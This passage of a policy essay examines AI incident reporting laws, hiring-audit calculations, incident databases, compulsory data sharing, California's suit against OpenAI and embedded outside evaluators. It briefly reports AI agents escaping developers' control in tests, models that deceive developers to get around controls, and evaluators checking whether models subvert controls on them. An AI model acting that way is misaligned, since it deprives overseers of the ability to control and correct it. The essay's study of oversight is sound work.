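The code focuses on four large-scale risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is an effect on users, so a developer who took the code seriously would have to study how its model changes what people believe, but not whether recruiters had stopped reading applications themselves.

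California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so developers don't have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face on that basis. The break-in might still fall under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Large developers must also disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but has a shorter reporting deadline.

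Neither state law would catch a biased hiring product, but employment rules can. Since October 2025, California's civil-rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, so an investigator would at least have something to examine. The Illinois amendment makes employers liable for AI that has a discriminatory effect, but it doesn't require them to calculate how often each group gets an interview.

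New York City's law does require that calculation. An auditor takes the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex, racial and ethnic group, and divides it by the share for the group with the highest rate. The audit could still miss what happened to Marta. Suppose the tool selects 7% of women with a visible pregnancy or small child, and 10% of men and all other women. If the first group makes up 5% of the women who apply, the overall rate for women is 9.85%, and the audit reports a ratio of 0.985, where 1 means equal rates.

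Regulators will also have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring, and have little agreed guidance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews unresolved questions from planning to mitigation, but leaves out monitoring and reporting to keep the scope manageable.

### Counting incidents without counting use

Public incident databases are meant to fill some of the gap. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI helped to found, and the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both rely heavily on news coverage. The Hugging Face breach was certain to appear in them, but Marta's rejection would appear only if she worked out what had happened and a journalist covered it. A rise in recorded incidents may therefore reflect more harm from AI or more news coverage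 of it.

Drug regulators have decades of experience with a better system that has a similar weakness. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to the FDA, so it doesn't have to rely on news coverage. But the reports don't show how many people took the drug, so the FDA can't calculate how common a side effect is from the reports alone. Many side effects also go unreported, and some get reported twice.

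Regulators can partly get around this by comparing reports with other reports. Suppose an authority has 250 complaints about one hiring product and 10,000 about other AI products. If 30 of the first group (12%) and 400 of the second (4%) concern discrimination, the hiring product's share is three times as high, which suggests that someone should look at it more closely. This comparison can mislead, because the product's share also falls when people complain more about something else. If a faulty update brought in another 500 complaints about crashes, the share concerning discrimination would drop to 4% and the warning would disappear, even though the product was just as biased as before.

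Usage data would supply the denominator:

| Hiring product | Complaints of discrimination | Applications screened | Complaints per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 3 million | 1 |
| B | 10 | 50,000 | 20 |

Product A has more complaints, but product B's rate is 20 times higher. Comparing these rates would still be unfair if only B's customers told applicants about the AI system, because more of B's applicants would know to complain, and usage data can't correct for unreported harm.

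The FDA therefore also uses a network called Sentinel, in which insurers and health systems keep their own patient records, run the agency's queries on them and send back totals. A similar network for AI could measure how often a harm occurs without storing conversations centrally. Pratt and Tanjaya give another example, the US traffic safety agency's sample of crashes reported to the police, which officials use to judge the costs and benefits of safety measures. They found no agreed organisation, process or database that could do this for general-purpose AI models.

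### Should sharing be compulsory?

Pratt and Tanjaya want policymakers to consider rules where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest. Their review supports this, since it found that voluntary sharing had made very little progress where companies didn't benefit from it. Stein and colleagues also want governments to collect and combine the data.

President Trump, by contrast, praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the companies to themselves, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). His administration signed a voluntary accord with six of them on September 29, 2026. The companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test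 if an AI model is safe* (2026).

The main argument for confidentiality, given in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. This is a good argument against publishing everything, but a weak one against giving aggregate figures to a regulator that must keep them secret. An attacker would gain little from knowing, for example, how many job applications a model helped to screen last year.

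Privacy is a more serious obstacle, because logs can contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Aggregating the logs reduces this problem but makes rare harms harder to find. Cost is another obstacle, especially for small deployers. A developer with its own research team can produce usage statistics every month, but a software company with six employees would struggle.

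Legal risk may be what most discourages companies from measuring harm, because their opponents can use the results in court. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. If only careful companies measure their effects, plaintiffs will find damaging figures only at those companies. Requiring every company to measure the same things would remove the legal advantage of not measuring.

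Legal demands for evidence can also fail in practice. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and sued the company on November 16, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoena with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. His office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during tests but hasn't answered detailed questions about those cases.

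No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The two sides appear to disagree about who should choose the evidence, and OpenAI can publish a great deal without answering a regulator's question.

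### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they worried about exposing trade secrets. One source said Anthropic later became more open.

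On October 15, Anthropic announced that METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, but it needs approval to publish.

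OpenAI announced four evaluators in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. Their terms are narrower.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to subvert the controls on them | They need pre-approval to talk to staff, or must involve OpenAI first |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
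| Transluce | Spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships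 with evaluators over time.

The criticism seems fair when the work is compared with what was promised, but the work could still be valuable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes access to evidence from training, testing and internal use, which outside evaluators rarely get. The evaluators can also disclose some of what OpenAI prevented them from checking. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers will therefore have some idea of how much the restrictions mattered. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

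None of the projects would uncover a biased hiring product either. Anthropic doesn't let METR see customer data, and OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. The limit on customer data protects people's privacy, but it leaves the evaluators with little evidence about effects on users. Tests can't easily provide that evidence because their results may reveal little beyond the test settings, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR.

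The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. This protects its independence, but it has to find other funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluation needs a viable business model.

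Employees may also hesitate to help. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if employees do speak, Apollo's agreement prevents it from publishing what it learns in those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.
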